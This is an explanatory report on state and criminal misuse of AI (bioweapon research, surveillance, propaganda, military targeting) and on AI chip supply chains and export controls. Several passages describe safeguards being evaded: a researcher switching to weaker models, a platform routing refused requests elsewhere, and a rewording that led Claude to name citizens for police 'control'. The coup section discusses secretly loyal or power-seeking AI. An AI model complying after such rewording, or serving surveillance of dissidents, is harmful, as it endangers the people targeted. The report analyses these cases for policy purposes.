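Developers have restricted their models without waiting for a trial to prove them dangerous. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. It can no longer say the same of its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 and other recent models with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's new open-weight model, Beam, refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent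 of harmful requests of all kinds. That rate offers less protection than it would for a hosted model, because users can retrain Beam.

The safeguards of 2025 were not much of an obstacle. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report suggest that filters now work better on the topics they cover. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic judges that these two models gave mostly clerical help.

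In another case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for work, planned at a military institute, that could make a virus more transmissible. The platform's developers then set it up to use another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

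The other three cases were harder to classify. A customer of an illicit reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how certain viruses escape the immune system. Two researchers used Claude in computer design work on toxins. The filters let most of this through by design, because such research can also lead to medicines and the filters are meant mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

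The published evidence shows that state-linked scientists want these models badly enough to hide their identity, but not that they were making weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. When it examined 30 days of use linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian science. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

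### Is it worse to help novices or experts?

Most trials have studied novices, because there are so many of them that even a small gain in skill could add many possible attackers. Critics reply that experts are the more urgent concern. Experts already have the manual skills and often a laboratory, can tell when a model is wrong, and need less help to become dangerous, so with AI they are likely to reach that point before novices do.

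Part of the disagreement is about whether AI adds more risk by helping experts or by helping novices. Suppose that ten experts and a thousand novices want to carry out an attack, and that without AI each expert has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and each novice a 0.01 per cent chance. If AI doubles the experts' chances, it adds one expected successful attack. If it multiplies the novices' chances by five, it adds 0.4. With enough novices, or few enough malicious experts, helping the novices would add more, but nobody knows the real numbers.

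In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they believe that much of the risk comes from people other than novices, or that novices would face obstacles besides laboratory skill.

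A laboratory trial with experts would help answer the question, but none seems to have been published. METR's author expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and an experiment testing whether AI helps experts do dangerous work would itself need close supervision. Anthropic's planning trial suggests that AI does help experts, at least with planning.

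### Design models need few chips

Experts also have the most to gain from biological design models. Developers train these on protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to propose new proteins or predict what a mutation will do. Someone still has to make and test the designs.

Such models need little compute by the standards of frontier AI. One of the larger ones is Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. About 700 H100s could do that in 90 days, and 100,000 could do more than a hundred times as much. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, took this difference into account by requiring developers to report general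 models above 10^26 FLOP, but models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23, which 32 H100s could reach in 90 days.

Running a finished design model takes far less computing power than training one. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery model design toxic molecules instead, and it produced 40,000 in six hours. These were only candidate chemicals, not organisms or finished weapons, but a limit on chips would have to be extraordinarily tight to prevent such a small computation. Developers can instead withhold data, as the Arc Institute did when it left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data.

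### Checking orders for DNA

Many biological projects, harmless or not, depend on DNA that a specialist company makes to order. Before filling an order, the company can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is and why they want it. These checks do not depend on chips, and work the same way whether the customer got the design from a frontier model, a laptop or a textbook.

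Screening has gaps, though. Many large suppliers screen their orders voluntarily, but that does not bind the rest of the industry, and the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts DNA screening among the weak points in current safeguards. AI may also help people get past screening. Liu and colleagues set this as one of their computer tasks, and every AI agent they tested did better than the median expert. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software often missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, but that an update caught most of them. So screening can partly keep up with AI if suppliers install the updates.

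Screening is most useful against people who have to buy their DNA, because a government with its own laboratories can make it. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which other countries would have to deter.

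## How do governments use AI for surveillance, propaganda and war?

Unlike a criminal, a government can order a phone company to hand over its records, pay for years of AI development, and run a model on its own chips, where no AI company can monitor it. Its officials also tend to believe they are doing their job. Chinese police who track people with grievances call the work "stability maintenance", and American officers who choose bombing targets regard their work as lawful war.

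People therefore disagree about which of these uses are misuse, and they usually judge their own side more leniently. But we can ask of every government whether it set out to harm people who had done nothing wrong, and whether a court or another independent body could have stopped it. In war, the first question is mostly about civilians, since the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers.

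Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, and it is lopsided. The six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report come from China, Russia and Yemen. The American military used Claude under contract, so the report does not list its work as misuse.

### Surveillance

Watching a population used to take a lot of labour. Engineers had to build the systems, and analysts had to read and translate messages, decide who mattered and write reports.

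Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, had used Claude in place of engineers to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, texts and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer who is meeting in secret. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber designed the platform to write a dossier on any phone number without one. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped the design work but not the platform, which runs on local machines with local models.

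China and Iran have used AI to read and analyze material for surveillance. A Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals, Presbyterian leaders in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, and its reports noted scandals and other potential leverage. An Iranian unit used AI to analyze 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to watch.

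AI also gave surveillance operators skills they lacked. A China-based operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. China calls these units terrorists, and many governments recruit informants inside armed groups. The operator also searched for people whose relatives still lived in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could threaten them. That search is harder to defend, as is the monitoring of Uyghur journalists abroad.

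Claude sometimes refused surveillance requests. It declined to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report for a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but when the user reworded the request, Claude named ten private citizens for "control". Control can mean intercepting people before they file a complaint or summoning them for a coercive interview. A state security bureau used Claude to find the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote up the methods it used as a manual for colleagues.

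AI saved a lot of labour in these cases, but an AI company that sees a dossier may not know what the police did with it. Some of this work still takes a lot of resources, even with AI. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese law enforcement campaign against dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

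### Propaganda

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), its local staff wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for progress reports to their superiors, but also for forged documents and scripts for fake recordings.

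The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. Their social media comments drew few likes or replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that it gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. In one Russian forgery, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Russians also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT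 for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one event, and that a Polish article about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. These reactions were real, but they do not show that anyone changed their mind, and the operators' reports took credit for some events they had not caused.

AI probably mattered more to the Iranians than to the Russians. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians used it as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. The Iranians used AI to write prose natural enough for real outlets to publish, which he thinks they would have struggled to do a few years ago.

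Governments friendly to the West also use AI for propaganda. Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a Swiss organisation and wrote testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that they delivered it. In another case, one of the Russian state-media posts written with Claude had about 2,000 views.

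AI has made text very easy to produce, but it is still hard to get people's attention. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

### War

The best-documented military use of AI is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence to help officers choose targets, and Claude is one of its components. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the system suggested hundreds of targets in the opening strikes, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to newspaper accounts cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Maven also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal.

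American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Checking each for half an hour would take about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, or 500 hours in total. The American military can easily staff that, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the pace alone does not prove that the checks were cursory. But Defense One (2026) warned that the Pentagon's push for speed threatened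 to overwhelm its planners' ability to validate the data.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, but that does not settle whether AI helped choose the school. If the strike was a mistake, it was not misuse in the sense of deliberate harm, though careless checking would still be a grave fault. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm rose when the US military first tried AI targeting in Somalia, though other things may have changed at the same time.

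Faster targeting has not won the US its war with Iran. Nine months on, Iran is still striking American forces in the region. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Researchers in China have worked on tools with a similar purpose to Maven. Anthropic found that a user linked to the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was building software to rank which enemy radars and missile sites to suppress first. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Armies everywhere plan for wars they may never fight, and whether using this software or Maven counts as misuse depends mainly on the war and on who is targeted.

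The other weapons cases involved smaller teams. A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. In their design, a small onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. They had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They claimed that Russia's defence ministry funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the cell returned to Claude within hours to ask why. The builders in these cases already had the hardware and much of the expertise, and Claude added programming labour.

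### Does the Chinese military want American chips?

In January 2024 Reuters reported, from a review of public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of Nvidia chips that the United States no longer allowed to be exported to China. One People's Liberation Army unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s, the generation before the H100, and later a single H100.

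These documents are good evidence that demand exists, but it is hard to judge its size from them. A handful of chips is enough for a laboratory's modest experiments but far too few to train a frontier model. Larger purchases may never appear in public tenders, and an army can also rent computing power or use models that civilian companies have trained. The researcher with the Taiwan scenario ran a second model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to it, which suggests that losing access to Claude would have been more of an inconvenience than a serious setback.

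### Who decides what a defence ministry may do?

An AI company that sells to a government can set conditions, but the government may not accept them. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026). The company wanted a guarantee that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous targeting. The Defense Department responded by banning Anthropic but kept using Claude against Iran because Maven depended on it and no replacement was ready, Responsible Statecraft reported early in the war.

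By June the Pentagon had another supplier, Elon Musk's company xAI. A senior official said the military had used xAI's model Grok in the strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

Defence officials can reasonably object that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But the same argument would also have suppliers obey any other army, and many of those armies are accountable to no one. In either case, a company's refusal is a weak check because it works only while the customer has no other supplier.

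### Could obedient AI help a small group seize power?

The consultant in Mali did work that would once have needed a team, and someone on that team might have refused to leave out the court order or told a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this worry further in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that a few people, or even one, could take over a country using future AI systems that are better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

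*AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse. If AI could do their work, a ruler would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could lead to a coup. The head of a state or company could openly make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. The paper identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and it considers established democracies to be at risk too.

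A coup needs people with guns, and no AI system can replace an army today, but a plotter would only have to replace the people who refuse to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 10,000 people and only 500 are willing. It fails today, but it might succeed if machines could do the work of the other 9,500. The danger therefore grows gradually as armies and ministries automate, and it depends on whose orders the machines follow.

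Rivals would also have AI, which is a strong reply to the third route as long as several companies are close competitors, but a weaker one against a president who already commands all of a country's armed forces. Designers could also build systems that put the law above a leader's orders. Claude's refusals are a crude version of this, but the Chinese police case shows how easily a user can get around them, and a government that trains its own model could leave them out.

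A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, argues that an AI with its own goals could take power for itself during a coup. The plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it adds to the danger for everyone else, because an attempt could then end in a human dictatorship or in something worse.

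### How much computing power do these uses need?

The table gives rough estimates for a model with 100 billion weights, running on H100s that average 40 per cent of their top speed. The first row uses the Iranian unit's real number of tweets and assumes 100 word-fragments per tweet. The other workloads are invented for illustration, but they use the real number of SIM cards in Mali and the real number of people with access to Maven, which *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports as more than 100,000.

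| Task | Word-fragments | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 155,216 tweets once | 16 million | 1, for about two hours |
| Write 50 posts a day for each of 1,000 fake accounts | 5 million a day | 1, for about 40 minutes a day |
| Serve 100,000 military users, a million fragments a day each | 100 billion a day | about 580 |
| Read 5,000 fragments a day from each of 25 million phones | 125 billion a day | about 720 |
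| Do the same for 1.4 billion people | 7 trillion a day | about 40,000 |
| Run a million AI workers, each writing 50 fragments a second | 4.3 trillion a day | about 25,000 |

Written propaganda and the surveillance of selected people need so little computing power that a chip shortage would hardly affect them. Using an AI model to read everything that people write and say in a small country such as Mali would take hundreds of chips, which would be expensive for its government but not out of reach. In a country the size of China, it would take tens of thousands, so computing power would be a constraint. A government could cut the number of chips by about nine-tenths by using either a model a tenth of the size or simple keyword searches to decide what the model reads.

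The figure for AI workers is probably too low, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at processing input. It also leaves out the much larger computation needed to train workers that capable. Of these uses, the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe would depend most on having a large number of chips.

Military uses of AI vary in how much computing power they need. The Russian freelancers trained their target-recognition model on a rented GPU machine and planned to run the software on small computers inside the drones. A system like Maven needs far more computing power, and the estimate in the table leaves out satellite images and video, which could raise it considerably. The Pentagon's AI chief told a court in a sworn statement that xAI's data centres should be treated like munitions plants in future conflicts, according to Iran Herald's *Musk's Grok AI helped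 fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, a reprint from the Russian state outlet RT. The statement supported the government's attempt to intervene in a lawsuit that could restrict those data centres, so the AI chief had a reason to stress their importance.

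## Why is the supply of AI chips easier to control than the rest of AI?

Some uses of AI, such as reading everything that people in China write and say, would take tens of thousands of chips, so a government that could withhold chips could hinder them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are a better target for governments than data, algorithms or finished models, which anyone can copy once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, can do only a limited amount of work each second, and while one person is using that capacity nobody else can.

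### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large numbers of AI chips can be detected because they need space and electricity. A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs roughly 200 megawatts, about as much as 160,000 American homes. It also needs permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment that is visible from above. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. However, satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, and an owner might hide a site underground or inside a factory.

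Chips are excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A cloud company can close a customer's account or remove hackers it finds running programs on its chips. A developer that has released a model's weights can't stop people who have downloaded them from using them.

Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access to the chips can count them and multiply by their speed, whereas there is no comparable unit for the talent of a research team. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts every chip into "H100-equivalents". Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. These figures use rated speeds, but memory and software also affect how much useful work a chip does.

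The clearest example of concentration is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government refuses an export licence, the buyer can't get an equivalent machine from another manufacturer.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input to AI high on any of them. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they apply to industrial-scale compute. A few chips in an office are nearly as hard to find as a file, and the paper recommends leaving small-scale computing out of any controls.

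### From design to server

The table shows who dominates each step in making an AI chip. The shares come from Epoch AI and two market-research firms, TrendForce (*Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026) and Counterpoint Research (*Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026).

| Step | Leading firms | Latest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US), followed by Google, Amazon and AMD (US) and Huawei (China) | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing power in use, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
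| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All machines of the most advanced type | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication, all contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4%, second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| Fabrication, most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90%, 2025 | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
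| Packaging | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips | Epoch AI |
| Servers | Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (US) | Spread over several firms | |

Newcomers have had the most success in chip design. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. The main obstacle is software, because programmers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its chips, and a rival has to persuade them to start again. But a new American designer hardly weakens control over the supply, because it still relies on TSMC to make its chips.

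TSMC uses light to print each chip design onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and each weighs about 165 tons. A chipmaker without one can use an older deep ultraviolet machine and expose the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more, and each extra pass can introduce errors.

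A company that bought all the same machines as TSMC would still have to learn how to produce chips with few defects. Intel and Samsung come closest to matching TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both brought chips of the newest generation to market before TSMC did. This generation is called 2 nm, though the number no longer describes the size of anything on the chip. TSMC's position can therefore be challenged, but its nearest rivals are an American and a South Korean company that have made chips for decades.

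High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory chips stacked on top of one another so that they can feed data to the processor very fast. By the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The ranking among the three big makers can change quickly. The research firm Bernstein estimates from South Korean export figures that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Entering the market or adding capacity takes much longer. All three companies have effectively sold out, and 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that most of the new memory factories will not start production until 2028.

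TSMC then packages the processor and the memory together on a thin layer of silicon, with wiring too fine for conventional packaging. It expanded its capacity for this step nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. An established firm can evidently grow quickly here, but a newcomer would first have to get the process working, which TSMC had already done.

HBM and advanced packaging are also more specific to AI than advanced wafers are. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced wafers. Its later estimate for packaging is 80 to 85 per cent. A limit on HBM would therefore affect little besides AI, whereas a limit on advanced wafers would also affect phones and personal computers.

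Control is weakest at the last step, server assembly. Assembly takes less specialised equipment than the earlier steps, and Nvidia often delivers its chips to an assembler instead of to the company that will use them. A server may then pass through several more companies before anyone uses it.

### Fewer makers than nuclear goods have

Governments have controlled a dangerous technology through its supply chain before. Through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they coordinate exports of nuclear goods, including dual-use equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the group's list. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers.

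This difference matters because one uncooperative supplier can undo a control that all the others respect. With 59 makers, at least one is probably in a country that will not cooperate. If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea agreed on a control for the most advanced chips, it would cover nearly everything in the table except Huawei and SMIC.

But even with few makers, there are many chips to track. Nvidia alone will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and each is small enough to carry by hand. Inspectors who watch enrichment plants have far fewer places to visit. Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in another respect, because a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to buy new ones every few years, while weapons-grade plutonium stays usable for a very long time.

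### Who has the chips now?

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips made in China.

Ownership is also concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of all AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent above, which counts chips by location, not owner.

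The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Google, for example, uses some of its own for search and advertising. This arrangement is convenient for the US government, which can reach more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power through five American companies without any export rule. Those companies also know who their cloud customers are.

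According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and stood at about 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. Sites this large are hard to hide, but in early 2026 the large data centres that Epoch had located held only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The rest may be in smaller sites, or in large ones that nobody has mapped. Looking for big data centres is therefore a reasonable way to find someone training a leading model, but it would not account for every chip.

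Almost all these figures come from one research group, which works from company accounts, customs records and analysts' estimates. The gap between the American and Chinese shares is too large for plausible errors to reverse, but differences of a percentage point or two are not meaningful.

### Can China make its own?

If the supply chain is as hard to copy as Sastry and colleagues believe, a rich country should still be far behind after years of trying. China has had strong reasons to try since 2022, when the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips.

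Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, and that the average Huawei chip is about a seventh as fast. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal some 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch's margin of error. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping export controls and also puts the figure at about 4 per cent for 2026, assuming Huawei makes 2 million chips. China's total output is higher because Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others also design AI chips.

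Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. It compares better on memory. The version with HBM moves data about as fast as an H100, and if it costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's much newer B300. Memory speed matters because a chip running a finished model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Software is a bigger handicap. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

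SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei, has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's process also seems to produce more defects, which are a bigger problem for large chips. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. With one defect for every five square centimetres, 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre chips would have no defects, compared with 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre chips. Those are roughly the sizes of the processors in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch thinks Huawei made the processors smaller so that fewer would have defects.

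Epoch expects China not to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. That forecast is less certain than a count of chips, because a state-backed project can hide its progress.

Memory is the tightest constraint at present. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had 10 per cent of the world market for ordinary memory in the second quarter of 2026 and 9 per cent in the third, but it has only begun to make HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's output for 2026 shows how much this matters:

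| Memory in the chip | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a type common in phones | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches the figure The Wall Street Journal reported for Huawei's plans. An examination of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even China's strongest alternative to the foreign supply chain has relied heavily on foreign parts.

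The evidence supports Sastry and colleagues' claim that the supply chain is hard to copy, but Huawei still makes a lot of chips, even at 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. On paper, its production for 2026 has more than 20 times the computing power of the 40,000 H100s that it would take for AI to read everything people in China write and say. China lacks the capacity to match American companies at the largest scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

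### Chips already sold

Concentrated production gives governments much more control over new chips than over chips that buyers already have, which keep working whatever the seller's government later decides.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in that month alone. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Huawei chips, so the restriction took roughly two years to fully affect Huawei's production.

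Even so, control over new chips matters a great deal while the industry is growing this fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held steady, chips sold in the latest year would make up 60 per cent of all computing power ever sold. A country that had 10 per cent of the world's total and received no more chips would have 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two. If growth slowed, its share would fall more slowly.

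Developers also stop using older chips to train frontier models. For leading chip designs, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. But a chip that is too old to train a leading model can still run one that has already been trained, and a country whose share of the world's computing power has shrunk to 1.6 per cent still has all its chips. A government can set conditions for data centres on its own territory. It can also block further chip exports, but it cannot switch off chips that are already abroad unless someone built in a way to do so.

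## Which AI chips may be exported, and to whom?

US law allows companies to export AI chips but requires a government licence for certain chips, buyers and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Under the rules in force in December 2026, Nvidia can normally ship H100s to a German carmaker without a licence, but it needs one to ship them to a Malaysian carmaker or to a Chinese carmaker's subsidiary in Germany.

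### How a licence works

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any of these can trigger a licence requirement. If a licence is required, the exporter sends the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) an application that describes the chips, the buyer and the purpose, and BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State. Officials review applications for some destinations case by case, and for others they start from a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome. A licence can carry conditions, such as a limit on who may use the chips.

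US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. If a dealer in Dubai sells a server to a buyer in Kazakhstan, US law treats the sale as a "reexport". A change of owner or use within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require its own licence, and a wilful breach can carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

Many of Nvidia's chips never enter the United States, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and ships them to assemblers in Asia. The US government claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. For AI chips, the rule applies only above certain performance thresholds. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, so a chip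 that a Chinese firm designs and TSMC makes can need a US licence to travel from Taiwan to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the same approach to more chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory.

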